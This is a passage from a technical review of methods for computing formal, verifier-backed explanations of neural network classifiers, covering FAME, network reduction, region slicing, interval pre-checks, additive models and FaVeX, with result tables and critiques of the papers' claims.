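The program maximizes the number of freed features while keeping every rival's total below zero. Each freed feature adds to every rival's total, and the additions for rival j must sum to less than −sⱼ. This is a knapsack problem, the task of packing as many items as possible without exceeding a limit, but with a separate limit for each rival.

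With two classes there is only one rival, and the program can sort the features by cost and free the cheapest ones until the budget runs out. No other batch can be larger, because any batch of the same size costs at least as much. With more classes the problem is NP-hard. A mixed-integer solver can handle moderate sizes, but the FAME team prefers a greedy rule:

1. Divide each feature's cost for each rival by that rival's budget, and keep the largest of these fractions as the feature's score.
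2. Take the feature with the lowest score that the program has not yet considered.
3. Free it if the certificate still holds for the whole batch. Otherwise leave it fixed.
4. Repeat until no feature is left to consider.

In an example from *FAME*, the two rival classes have budgets of 10 and 20, and freeing each of three features would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. The features' scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3. The rule frees the third feature and then the first, which together use 5 and 11. The second stays fixed because freeing all three would use 12, more than the first budget allows, so no method could free more than two features here.

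The rule can also free far fewer features than possible. Suppose two rivals have budgets of 1 each, and three features cost (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6). The rule frees the first feature because it has the lowest score, and then neither of the others fits. The best batch is the other two, which use 0.6 of each budget. The gap grows with the number of classes. With nine rivals, one feature that costs 0.5 for every rival would block nine features that each cost 0.6 for a different rival, so the rule would free one feature where nine were possible.

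The greedy rule has so far done better on trained networks. On four small image classifiers, one round of the rule left on average 6.3 to 9.1 more features fixed than an exact solver did, and ran 9 to 13 times as fast.

FAME is only partly free of a traversal order, the order in which a search goes through the features, though the paper presents it as free of any. The scores don't change within a round, so the greedy rule amounts to sorting the features once and going down the list. VeriX+ also ranks features by bounds, but FAME's program can test the whole list without calling a verifier again and can rerank the remaining features in the next round.

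An early version of this idea already saved a lot of time. *Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks* (Boumazouza, 2025) compared three ways to compute an explanation. The first used only a complete verifier, the second tried adversarial attacks and linear bounds before calling it, and the third added batch freeing. The paper tested them on an MNIST classifier and an Airbus model that predicts stress in an aircraft structure from 216 inputs. For the Airbus model, the guarantee was that the outputs stay stable, not that the class stays the same.

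| | Complete verifier only | Attacks and bounds first | Batch freeing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus model, time | 19 min | 11 min | 2.14 s |
| Airbus model, fixed features | 107 | 72 | 36 |
| Airbus model, calls to complete verifier | 216 | 13 | 4 |
| MNIST, time | 3,877 s | 1,783 s | 496 s |
| MNIST, fixed pixels | 111.85 | 111.85 | 110.93 |
| MNIST, calls to complete verifier | 784 | 143 | 134 |

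A single bound computation freed 176 of the 216 inputs on average for the Airbus model, and 286 of 784 pixels for MNIST. On MNIST, the attacks and ordinary bounds had already eliminated most calls to the complete verifier, and batch freeing mainly reduced the number of bound computations from 583 to 304.

### Letting only a few features vary at a time

A bound that lets every feature vary at once is often too loose to certify anything. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 pixels with weight 1, and each pixel can move by 0.05. The neuron's input can shift by up to 39.2 if all the pixels move, but only by up to 0.5 if at most ten do. With the smaller shift, the neuron is much more likely to stay on or stay off throughout the region, in which case it needs no approximation.

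FAME therefore computes its bounds over a smaller region, which contains the inputs within ε of v that differ from v in at most m features. An abductive explanation has to hold when all the free features change together, and the bounds still guarantee this if the freed batch F has at most m features. Any input within ε of v that agrees with v on every fixed feature can differ from v only on F, so it differs in at most m features and lies inside the smaller region, where the bounds are valid.

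A larger m allows larger batches but loosens the bounds, possibly too much to certify those batches. A suitable m is not known in advance, so the program runs the greedy rule for every m from 1 to the number of remaining features and keeps the largest batch.

The program then starts another round, in which all the freed features can vary within ε, along with at most m of the others. This region is smaller than one in which any features can vary, up to the same total number, because it specifies which features are already free. In the example of the 784-pixel sum, suppose the first round freed ten pixels whose weight is only 0.1. Letting those ten and any ten others vary can shift the neuron's input by 0.55, but letting any twenty vary could shift it by 1. The tighter bounds may certify features that failed in the previous round, and the rounds continue until one frees nothing.

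Two steps of the pseudocode in *FAME* would break the guarantee if implemented literally. The first checks that the batch has at most m features before adding another, so the batch can reach m + 1. Consider a network in which logit A is always 1 and logit B is 2·ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), with the observed input (1, 1), ε = 1 and m = 1. While only one feature moves, the neuron's input never exceeds 0, so B's lead over A stays at −1 and each feature contributes 0 to the bound. The printed check therefore lets the program free both features, but at (0, 0) logit B is 2 and the network predicts B. The check should require fewer than m features.

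The second concerns later rounds, where the printed procedure adds up the contributions of the new batch only, although the total must also include the features that are already free. In the small network with slope 1 and ε = 1, suppose the first round frees feature 1. In the second round, with m = 1, the bound is again 1.5 − x1 − x2 − x3. Without the contribution of feature 1, freeing feature 2 gives −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, and the program accepts it. The true total is −1.5 + 1 + 1 = 0.5, and (0, 0, 1) is a counterexample.

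These are probably slips in the pseudocode, because the proofs in the appendix assume that the whole free set passes the certificate. But either error could go unnoticed in an implementation, since the later steps only test whether more features can join the free set. A last query on the final set would catch either error.

### Testing the remaining features one by one

When the rounds stop, the program tests the remaining features individually. For each one, it computes new linear bounds with that feature and all the freed ones varying, and frees the feature if the proof succeeds. After each success it starts again from the beginning of the list, so 784 pixels would need 784 × 785 / 2 = 307,720 bound computations in the worst case. The FAME team expects the number to be much closer to linear in practice, and the program can run many of these computations in parallel on a GPU.

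The result is what the team calls an abstract minimal explanation, a sufficient set from which linear bounds cannot remove another feature.

With one fixed set of bounds, every part of a certified batch also passes the certificate, so no pair of features can be certified only together. *FAME* gives a supposed example of such a pair in its appendix, to show that testing features individually could miss it. The bound at the observed input is s and the two features have costs c₁ and c₂, with s + c₁ > 0 and s + c₂ > 0, but s + c₁ + c₂ ≤ 0. These numbers are impossible under the paper's own definition. Subtracting the first inequality from the last gives c₂ < 0, but a cost can't be negative, because a feature can always stay at its observed value, which lies within its range.

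The limitation still applies because the program recomputes the bounds for each test and may use a different slope. Suppose logit A is 0.5 + ReLU(1.6p + 1.6q − 2.3), logit B is 0, and the observed input is p = q = 1, with both features ranging over [0, 1]. Logit A always exceeds logit B by at least 0.5. The common rule sets the slope to 1 when the neuron's highest input is larger in absolute value than its lowest, and to 0 otherwise.

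| Free features | Range of the neuron's input | Slope | Lower bound on A's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | −0.7 to 0.9 | 1 | −0.2 |
| q | −0.7 to 0.9 | 1 | −0.2 |
| p and q | −2.3 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neither feature passes the test alone, but the two pass together. A program that tested them one at a time would keep both, although the true explanation is the empty set. Tuning the slope for each test, as α,β-CROWN does, would avoid this failure.

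### Results on digits and traffic signs

The FAME team compared their method with VeriX+ on four networks that Wu and colleagues had trained, with ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for the GTSRB traffic signs. Each cell gives the average number of fixed features and the time per image, over those of 100 images for which some feature had to stay fixed. The last column gives the results when VeriX+, using the exact verifier Marabou, tried to shrink FAME's explanation further.

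| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, one round | FAME, repeated rounds | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280.16, 13.87 s | 448.37, 0.35 s | 225.14, 8.78 s | 224.41, 13.72 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 159.78, 56.72 s | 190.29, 0.51 s | 122.09, 5.60 s | 113.53, 33.75 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313.42, 56.18 s | 243.18, 0.97 s | 332.74, 5.26 s | 332.66, 9.26 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338.28, 185.03 s | 379.34, 1.35 s | 322.42, 7.42 s | 322.42, 138.12 s |

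The combined method produced smaller explanations than VeriX+ alone on three of the four networks, by 20% and 29% on the two MNIST networks and by 5% on the convolutional traffic-sign network. This is possible even though FAME's proofs are weaker than an exact verifier's, because VeriX+ finds a minimal explanation, which is not necessarily small, and FAME approaches the problem differently. Most of the gain on MNIST came from repeated rounds, which halved the size of the fully connected network's explanations.

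The exception is the fully connected traffic-sign network. The combined method was six times as fast there, but its explanations averaged 332.66 features against 313.42 for VeriX+ alone, which contradicts the claim in *FAME* that its explanations are consistently smaller. In the same row, one round left 243.18 features fixed, but repeated rounds left 332.74. Repetition should never enlarge an explanation, because the first of the repeated rounds tries every count limit and the later steps only free more features. The two averages probably come from different settings or different images, unless one of them is wrong. If the one-round figure is right, a single round of FAME produced explanations about 70 features smaller on average than those of VeriX+, in under a second.

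The speed-up also depends on whether the user needs a proof that the explanation is minimal. The largest reported figure, 25 times, comes from comparing 7.42 seconds with 185.03 on the convolutional traffic-sign network, but FAME's explanation at that point is not proven minimal. Running VeriX+ afterwards to get that proof brings the time to 138.12 seconds, a saving of a quarter. On the fully connected MNIST network, the combined method saves almost no time.

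Another reason for caution about the MNIST gains is that VeriX+ found much smaller explanations in tests by Wu and colleagues, which used the same ε and networks with the same layers. Those explanations averaged 179.5 pixels for the fully connected network and 100.8 for the convolutional one. In the FAME comparison, VeriX+'s explanations are more than 50% larger than these in both cases, and even FAME's are larger. Different images, time limits or hardware may account for this (the FAME team used a laptop-class Apple chip). The comparison within the table is fair only if VeriX+ had enough time to do its best, and on MNIST it appears not to have.

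The count limit itself seems to help. Without it, FAME's explanations were mostly about as large as those of VeriX+, or larger.

### The reported distance from a minimal explanation

FAME also measures how many unnecessary features the linear bounds leave in an explanation. This distance to minimality is the number of features in FAME's explanation that the closest minimal explanation doesn't contain. To find it, FAME first attacks each remaining feature with one step along the gradient's sign. A successful attack proves that the feature has to stay. VeriX+ then tries to free the features whose attacks failed.

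*FAME* gives the average distance as 44.21 for the fully connected MNIST network and 104.09 for the convolutional one. But those figures are the average sizes of the candidate set, and the sizes of the explanations before and after VeriX+ lead to very different ones:

| Network | Candidate features left after the attacks | Features that VeriX+ removed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 44.21 | 0.73 |
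| MNIST, convolutional | 104.09 | 8.56 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 11.93 | 0.08 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 219.57 | 0 |

The candidate set gives only an upper limit on the distance, because a feature that resists a weak attack may still be necessary. The number of features that VeriX+ removed equals the distance only if Marabou settled every query. Otherwise the true distance lies between the values in the two columns. The distance is least certain for the convolutional traffic-sign network, where VeriX+ spent about 130 seconds per image on roughly 220 candidates and freed none of them.

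### A residual network on CIFAR-10

The largest network in the experiments is ResNet-2B, a benchmark from the verification competition. It classifies CIFAR-10 images and has two residual blocks, which are groups of layers whose input is added to their output. The team treated each of the 1,024 pixels as one feature, so freeing a pixel frees its three colour values together, and allowed changes of up to 2/255. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory on this network.

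One round of FAME freed an average of 5.53 pixels per image. Repeated rounds freed 476.38, about 46% of the image, in 32 minutes on a data-centre GPU. This is the strongest evidence for the count limit and the repeated tightening, because the bounds freed very few pixels until they were tightened. The greedy rule came within 0.4% of the exact solver.

After the rounds and the final one-by-one tests, the average number of freed pixels was 240.84. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier average of 476.38, because the final tests can only free more pixels. The lower average covers what the team calls the full dataset, so the higher one may come from a subset of easier images. The difference affects how easy the explanations are to read, since an explanation contains about 548 pixels if 476 are free, but about 783, or three quarters of the photograph, if 241 are free.

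The team believes these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. They may be the first for a network with residual connections, but not for one this large. ResNet-2B has several thousand ReLU neurons, while *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, first released in December 2025, reports explanations of three CIFAR-10 images for a plain convolutional network with 230,000.

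## Making the checks cheaper with smaller networks, divided regions and simpler architectures

*FAME* saves time by calling an exact verifier less often. Researchers have also reduced the computation each check needs. Some shrink the network before checking it, some simplify the problem given to the solver, and some train a different kind of network, for which the smallest explanation is much easier to find.

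### Replacing neurons with intervals

Many neurons barely change over a small box. A sigmoid neuron, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, stays close to 1 whenever its input is large. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike over the box, using a construction from *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023):

1. Compute an interval that contains each neuron's output over the box.
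2. Delete a group of neurons with similar outputs.
3. Multiply each deleted neuron's interval by its outgoing weights and add the results to the constants in the next layer.

Those constants are now intervals, so the reduced network returns an interval for each logit. If the predicted class's interval lies entirely above every other class's at every input in the box, the set being checked is sufficient.

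In the small network with feature 1 fixed and ε = 0.8, the second hidden neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1. Replacing that neuron with the interval [0, 1] gives logit A the range x1 + [0, 1] = [1, 2]. Logit A is always above logit B, which is 0.5, so {1} is sufficient.

The proof also holds for the original network because each deleted neuron's true output lies in its interval. The true sums in the next layer therefore lie in that layer's intervals, and the same argument applies layer by layer up to the logits. If the predicted class's interval is above every other class's, its true logit is also the highest.

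If a proof fails on the reduced network, the full network's prediction may still be guaranteed. In the earlier example with a third class C, whose logit is x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5, the full network predicts A throughout the box when feature 1 is fixed at ε = 0.9, with a margin of at least 0.5. Without the second hidden neuron, logit A is only known to lie in [1, 2], while logit C is 1.5 at the observed input (1, 1, 1). The proof on the reduced network therefore fails at that input, but the counterexample is called spurious because the true logit A there is 2.

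### Refining the network until the answer is certain

Bassan and colleagues combine the reduced networks with the deletion algorithm. For each feature in turn, their program does the following:

1. Build a reduced network for the box in which this feature can vary too, starting with 10% of the neurons.
2. If the reduced network gives a proof, free the feature.
3. If it gives a counterexample, run the original network on it. If the class changes there too, the feature has to stay fixed.
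4. If the counterexample is spurious, restore another 10% of the neurons and test again.

The queries get harder as more features are allowed to vary, so the program starts checking each new feature at the network size that worked last time. The paper's example network, which has three hidden neurons and predicts class 2, shows why refinement helps. All merged neurons share one interval to keep the arithmetic simple.

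| Fixed features | Merged neurons | Class 1 logit | Class 2 logit | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | all three | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| 3 | all three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
| 3 | the first two | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

The program frees a feature only after a valid proof and keeps one only after a genuine counterexample. It therefore makes the same decisions as deletion on the full network and returns the same minimal explanation if both process the features in the same order. This assumes that the verifier can decide every query once all the neurons are restored. The verifier used, CORA, works with approximate enclosures, so it may leave some queries undecided, and the explanation may then contain unnecessary features.

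They tested the method on a digit classifier with seven hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons and on convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset. The radius was 0.01 for the digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for CIFAR-10, where the network was not very robust. The table gives averages per image. The size rows show how many pixels were still fixed when a time limit of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 seconds ran out.

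| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, full network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Time, reduced networks | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Pixels at the time limit, full network | 408.7 | 448.7 | 502.4 |
| Pixels at the time limit, reduced networks | 204.4 | 308.2 | 230.6 |

The size rows reflect speed, since both methods would reach the same set if they had time to finish. The 502.4 is doubtful because the same mean and standard deviation also appear for a traffic-sign network held at 10% of its neurons, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. The 56% time saving does not depend on this figure.

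Most of the speedup comes from coarse networks. For traffic signs, an average query took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. But a coarse network that is never refined leaves too many features fixed. At 10%, the digit explanations stopped shrinking at 507 pixels. The gain also depends on the activation function. When the digit classifier used ReLU instead of sigmoid, with a limit of 20 seconds, the explanations shrank only from 440 to 380 pixels. On a medical text benchmark with few nonlinear neurons, the time fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds.

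### How often heuristic explanations fail the check

Bassan and colleagues ran two sampling methods on the same task, Anchors and SIS, which also looks for a small set of features that preserves the prediction. Over 100 images per data set, the share of explanations that were sufficient was:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS | 22% | 0% | 6% |

These boxes are small, so unrealistic inputs far from the image cannot explain the failures, though they might explain those in the earlier tests over the whole domain. If undecided queries counted as failures, the true shares of correct explanations are somewhat higher. Anchors took about a second or less per image, so it remains useful to someone who doesn't need a guarantee. SIS is harder to justify on the digits, where it took 323 seconds, more than twice as long as the method with proofs.

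### Cutting the region into slices

Queiroz and colleagues divide the region and keep the network whole. They cut a feature's range at its midpoint and check the two halves separately. A neuron that can be on or off over the whole range may be always on or always off in one half, and the solver then needs no binary variable for it there.

In the small network with feature 1 fixed and ε = 0.6, features 2 and 3 range from 0.4 to 1, so the second neuron's input lies between −0.2 and 1. If we cut feature 2's range at 0.7, the input is at least 0.1 in the upper half, so the neuron is always on there and needs no binary variable. In the lower half it could still be on or off. Over the whole domain, a cut at 0.5 leaves the neuron undecided in both halves, so the split replaces one query with two for little benefit.

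As with the cases in branch-and-bound, every input lies in one of the halves, so slicing never changes the answer. The number of slices doubles with each feature cut, so Queiroz and colleagues cut at most three features, chosen at random. The table shows the change in total time from cutting three features instead of none.

| Data set | Two hidden layers | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | +10% | −9% | +19% |
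| Hepatitis | +122% | +17% | +35% |
| Australian | +6% | +2% | −37% |
| Heart-Statlog | +36% | −16% | −40% |
| Glass | +18% | +27% | −21% |

Slicing slowed every two-layer network but sped up three of the five four-layer ones, including the two that had taken longest. Queiroz and colleagues link the gains to the number of binary variables removed. That fits the Australian data, where slicing removed 23% of the variables, but not Heart-Statlog, where the share removed rose only from 3% to 4.75% and the time still fell by 40%. Tighter bounds on the remaining neurons may explain that result, or the randomly chosen features may have worked well by chance. On the three-layer Auto network, the time went from 56 seconds to 49, 69 and 51 as they cut one, two and three features, so some of the differences are probably noise.

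### Trying intervals before the solver

Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, run interval propagation before each solver call and skip the call if the intervals already prove that the feature can vary without changing the prediction. Otherwise, they pass the intervals to the solver, which already has bounds for each neuron over the whole domain. The new bounds are often tighter because some features are now fixed. The program keeps the tighter lower and upper bounds for each neuron and removes the binary variable of any neuron that they show is always on or always off. It restores the old bounds before testing the next feature, because the new ones hold only for the current query.

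When the small network's features are tested in the order 1, 2, 3 over its whole domain, intervals alone show that feature 1 can vary, since logit A stays at or above 1. When feature 2 varies as well, logit A lies between 0 and 2, so intervals are inconclusive. But with x3 fixed at 1, the second neuron's input is x2, which is never negative, so the neuron is always on. Logit A is then x1 + x2, and the solver finds the counterexample (0, 0, 1) without any binary variables.

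They compared the method with that of Ignatiev and colleagues on 14 small networks. On the largest network for 64-pixel digits, with 12 neurons per layer, the total time for 180 images fell by 89%, from 3,505 to 376 seconds. On the largest MNIST network, with 8 neurons per layer, the total time for 20 images fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds. The method was slower on eight of the 14 networks, mostly the smallest ones, because its extra steps took longer than the solver had taken without them.

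Gomes and colleagues also report that solver time on that MNIST network fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13. This figure is hard to believe because intervals can prove only that a pixel may vary, so every pixel that stays fixed needs a solver call. The new solver times are also about three milliseconds per explained input on four of the five data sets, regardless of network size. This suggests that they cover roughly one call per input, so the total times are safer evidence.

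The networks in both studies have at most 16 neurons per layer. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) says that fixing neuron activations extends logic-based explanations to deep networks that earlier methods could not handle.

### Training a network that is easy to explain

A user who has not yet chosen a model can avoid much of the difficulty. A neural additive model computes a score

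F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each fᵢ is a small network that reads one feature, and a two-class model predicts by the sign of F. Suppose the score at the observed input is positive. The cost of freeing feature i is fᵢ(vᵢ) minus the lowest value of fᵢ over the feature's range. Because the features vary independently in a box, the lowest score is exactly F(v) minus the costs of all the free features. A set is therefore sufficient when the costs of the features outside it add up to less than F(v).

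FAME's certificate has the same form, but it uses loose bounds on the worst-case effect of freeing each feature, whereas the values here are exact. Freeing the features with the smallest effects first, as FAME does with two classes, therefore gives a smallest explanation here.

Finding each fᵢ's exact minimum is a small verification problem. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) narrow an interval around each minimum until the intervals no longer overlap and the features can be ranked. A binary search through the ranking then finds the explanation with a logarithmic number of queries to the whole model. On a breast cancer data set, the explanations averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds, compared with 16.3 features and 637 seconds for deletion with a sensitivity order. On HELOC credit data, the explanations were also smaller (5.6 features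 compared with 9.5) but took longer (318 seconds compared with 250).

People usually interpret additive models by plotting each fᵢ at sampled points. When the same researchers replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, computing the explanations took about five to seven seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of them on one credit data set and 25% on HELOC.

### When features interact

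A model of this kind cannot represent two features that matter only in combination. Refaeli and colleagues study additive models whose component networks may read several features each. The small network has this form, because its margin is

−0.5 + x1 + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1),

with one component for feature 1 and one for features 2 and 3. The margin at (1, 1, 1) is 1.5. Over the whole domain, freeing feature 2 alone costs 1, and so does freeing feature 3 alone. Freeing both also costs 1, because the ReLU cannot fall below 0. Adding up the separate costs would give 2, which exceeds the margin, and the search would miss the smallest explanation, {1}.

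Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the smallest explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for ordinary ReLU networks, even if each component reads only a small, fixed number of features. The proof uses logical formulas of the form "this condition holds, or that one, or …", where each condition involves a few yes/no features. The model represents such a formula with one component per condition, which outputs 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and a constant of −0.5. Its score is then positive exactly when some condition holds, so finding the smallest explanation would solve a logic problem already known to be Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The problem is hard because features can appear in several components.

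They offer two ways around this.

Limiting the overlap between components' inputs makes it possible to split the features into separate groups. Two features belong to the same group if some component reads both, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Groups share no features, so their costs add up exactly. A verifier bounds the cost of every subset of a group, and an integer program picks the smallest explanation. A group of at most s features has at most 2ˢ − 1 costs to bound. In the small network, the groups are {1} and {2, 3}, and the program returns {1}.

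Strong sufficiency is a stricter definition that lets each component choose its own value for a shared feature, which makes the components independent again. Any strongly sufficient set is sufficient, but some sufficient sets fail the stricter test. In one example, features 1 and 3 are fixed and two components share feature 2. One outputs −2 when x2 = 0 and 3 when x2 = 1, and the other does the opposite. The true score is 1 either way, but it falls to −4 if each component chooses the value of x2 that minimizes its own output.

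With the overlap limited, the explanations were smaller on average than those from deletion on all nine tabular data sets tested. On HELOC, which has 22 features, they contained 21% of the features, against 55% for deletion in a fixed order. Part of this gap reflects time, since deletion averaged about 50 minutes per input on HELOC. The method was faster than deletion on seven of the nine data sets. Refaeli and colleagues say that it was slower only on California Housing, but in their results deletion with a sensitivity order was also faster on Diabetes, taking 59 seconds against 69.

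Strong sufficiency did less well on size, producing the smallest explanations on only four of the nine data sets. For one heart patient, it returned five features where deletion returned eight. The proof that no smaller set exists covers only strongly sufficient sets, so an ordinary explanation with four or fewer features may exist, although Refaeli and colleagues say the result rules this out.

The loss of accuracy is hard to judge from these experiments. On California Housing, accuracy was 86.2% without interactions, 87.8% with limited overlap and 88.9% with all pairs. They also trained ordinary networks on two medical data sets, detected the strongest interactions and fitted additive models with only those interactions. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on one data set and from 86.9% to 83.6% on the other. The test sets were small, so these drops amount to four patients out of 154 and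 two out of 61.

Computation time rises quickly with larger interactions. On Bike Sharing, allowing up to four features per component instead of two raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. The average time per input rose from 4 minutes to 58, and only 32% of inputs received a usable explanation within the one-hour limit.

### What each route gives up

| Route | Can it explain an existing network? | What the user gives up |
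|---|---|---|
| Merging neurons | yes | minimality, if queries stay undecided or the user stops early |
| Slices | yes | time, on small networks and some larger ones |
| Intervals before the solver | yes | time, on small networks |
| Additive model, limited overlap | no | freedom to combine features, and perhaps some accuracy |
| Additive model, strong sufficiency | no | the smallest ordinary explanation, and some freedom in the model |

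Of these approaches, only additive models with limited overlap or no interactions offer an efficient way to compute a provably smallest explanation. For a network already in use, fitting an additive model to its strongest interactions does not replace the other approaches, because the proof then applies to the additive model. It does not establish anything about the original network, even on inputs where the two predict the same class.

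## What happens when the verifier runs out of time

Explaining an ordinary, non-additive network requires sending hard queries to a verifier with a time limit, and some of them time out. The standard treatment, which Wu and colleagues use in VeriX and VeriX+, is to keep a feature fixed when its query is undecided, so the final set is sufficient but may not be minimal.

This works well while timeouts are rare. On a large network, every feature in the explanation may be fixed because of a timeout, so the explanation reflects the limits of the verifier more than the behaviour of the network. Timeouts also tend to repeat. The search soon frees about as many features as the verifier can handle. Freeing one more makes the verifier time out, but rarely changes the margin enough to allow a counterexample. The search then fixes that feature again, so the next query is about as hard and also times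 out.

### Letting undecided features vary

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban propose another way to handle timeouts in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. Their algorithm, FaVeX, sorts the features into free, counterexample and undecided groups. For each new feature, it uses the verifier to check whether the class stays the same when that feature varies together with all the free and undecided ones.

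- If the verifier proves that it does, the feature joins the free group.
- If the verifier finds a counterexample, the feature joins the counterexample group and stays fixed in later queries.
- If the verifier reaches no answer, the feature joins the undecided group and keeps varying in later queries.

The explanation consists of the features for which the verifier found a counterexample and those it left undecided. Undecided features keep varying, so the region grows with each timeout and a counterexample eventually becomes easy to find.

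They call the result a verifier-optimal robust explanation and define it by three conditions:

1. The verifier proves the class with the free features varying, but not with any other single feature varying as well.
2. With the free and undecided features varying together, the verifier reaches no answer.
3. If any one counterexample feature varies too, the verifier finds a counterexample.

A complete verifier with unlimited time leaves no feature undecided, so the second condition no longer applies and the other two describe an ordinary abductive explanation. With a time limit, the explanation depends on the network, the verifier and the computer, so a faster machine may return a different explanation for the same image.

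### An example with nine features

The paper's example is a small classifier trained on breast cancer data, with nine features and ε = 0.6. It compares the standard deletion algorithm with the new treatment, taking the features in order from 1 to 9. Both free features 1 to 5 and then differ as follows:

| Feature tested | Standard: also varying | Answer | New: also varying | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
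| 6 | 1–5 | counterexample | 1–5 | counterexample |
| 7 | 1–5 | undecided | 1–5 | undecided |
| 8 | 1–5 | proved | 1–5, 7 | counterexample |
| 9 | 1–5, 8 | undecided | 1–5, 7 | counterexample |
| Explanation | | {6, 7, 9} | | {6, 7, 8, 9} |

The network has only four hidden neurons, so it has at most 16 on/off patterns and a complete verifier would settle every query. The timeouts must come from a very short time limit or loose bounds, which is reasonable in an illustration.

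The new result violates the first condition of the definition. Feature 8 is in the explanation, although the standard run shows that the verifier can prove the class with features 1 to 5 and 8 varying. According to the paper's theorem, FaVeX always returns a verifier-optimal explanation, and the proof is that this holds by construction. But once feature 7 is undecided, FaVeX includes it in every later query, so feature 8 is never tested with only the free features varying.

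A grouping that meets all three conditions exists. If the algorithm tests feature 8 before feature 7, it frees feature 8. Feature 7 then produces a counterexample, because features 1 to 5, 7 and 8 are exactly the ones that varied in the new run's query for feature 8. Feature 9 stays undecided, as in the standard run. The explanation is {6, 7, 9}, with 6 and 7 as counterexample features.

### What the groups mean

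The theorem fails when the verifier times out, but the counterexample and undecided features together are still sufficient. Each query that frees a feature proves that the class stays the same over a region in which all the free features vary, and perhaps some undecided ones too. The class therefore stays the same when only the free features vary. In the example, {6, 7, 8, 9} is sufficient because it contains the sufficient set {6, 7, 9}.

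The label "counterexample" means only that some input in the region is classified differently when this feature varies *together with the free and undecided ones*. De Palma and colleagues conclude that features 6, 8 and 9 matter more to the classification and feature 7 matters less. Together, the two runs support the opposite ranking for features 7 and 8. Feature 8 can vary as long as feature 7 stays fixed. The counterexample for feature 8 changes only features 1 to 5, 7 and 8, so every sufficient set that leaves 1 to 5 and 8 free has to contain 7. Any abductive explanation inside {6, 7, 9} therefore includes feature 7.

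The ranking is right if the undecided features could all vary together with the free ones and the verifier failed to prove it. The counterexample features are then sufficient by themselves, and none of them can be dropped, because each has a counterexample that leaves the others unchanged. They are therefore an abductive explanation. But if the undecided features have a counterexample that the verifier missed, a feature can get the label even though the explanation does not need it.

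The small network shows how. Suppose ε = 1, the order is 2, 1, 3, and the verifier misses the counterexample (0, 0, 1) when features 1 and 2 vary:

- Feature 2 is free, because logit A stays at 1 or more.
- Feature 1 is undecided.
- Feature 3 gets the counterexample label, because with all three features varying the verifier finds (0, 0, 0).

FaVeX would rank feature 3 above feature 1. Yet {1} is an abductive explanation and {3} is not even sufficient.

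Another deletion pass that starts from the returned set and varies only the free features would catch such cases. In the nine-feature example, it would free feature 8. But it would also bring back the slow queries that the new definition was meant to avoid.

### Where FaVeX saves time

FaVeX starts with the binary search from VeriX+ and gives each batch a tenth of the usual time limit. The first time the search narrows to a single feature that it cannot free, FaVeX stops using batches and tests the remaining features one by one. Because the features that are easiest to free come first in the order, few long runs of freeable features remain after that point, and more batch queries would mostly fail.

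FaVeX also reuses work from branch-and-bound, which splits a query into cases according to whether neurons are on or off. In the nine-feature example, the proof that frees feature 8 splits on one neuron and then splits the "off" case on another, which gives three cases. The query for feature 9 starts from those three cases. This is safe because every neuron is either on or off whichever features vary, so the cases still cover every input. Starting with too many cases can slow the next query, so FaVeX discards them above a set number. When testing features one by one, it also discards them after a timeout.

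FaVeX also uses the previous query when it searches for counterexamples. It starts from the input that came closest to changing the class in that query and varies only the new feature, trying 128 starting values in parallel. In the small network at ε = 1, a search with feature 1 free ends at (0, 1, 1), where logit A is 1. To find the counterexample (0, 0, 1) for feature 2, the next search only needs to lower x2. If this quick search finds nothing, the full verification still runs, so a failed search adds little time.

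Finally, FaVeX changes the order in which features are tested. VeriX+ ranks features by how far the predicted class's logit can fall when each one varies alone, while FaVeX uses how far the smallest margin can fall. If a feature doesn't change the predicted class's logit but raises a rival's, VeriX+ would rank that feature as harmless and try to free it early.

### Small networks

The first tests used the standard definition on fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 10 or 50 neurons each, over 100 images per data set. De Palma and colleagues ran the same verifier inside all three search methods to make the comparison fair. The table gives the average time per image in seconds.

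| Network and data | ε | Pixels fixed | One by one (VeriX) | Binary search (VeriX+) | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ReLUs, MNIST | 0.1 | 71 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| 20 ReLUs, GTSRB | 0.05 | 352 | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| 100 ReLUs, MNIST | 0.2 | 83 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| 100 ReLUs, GTSRB | 0.1 | 287 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| 100 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

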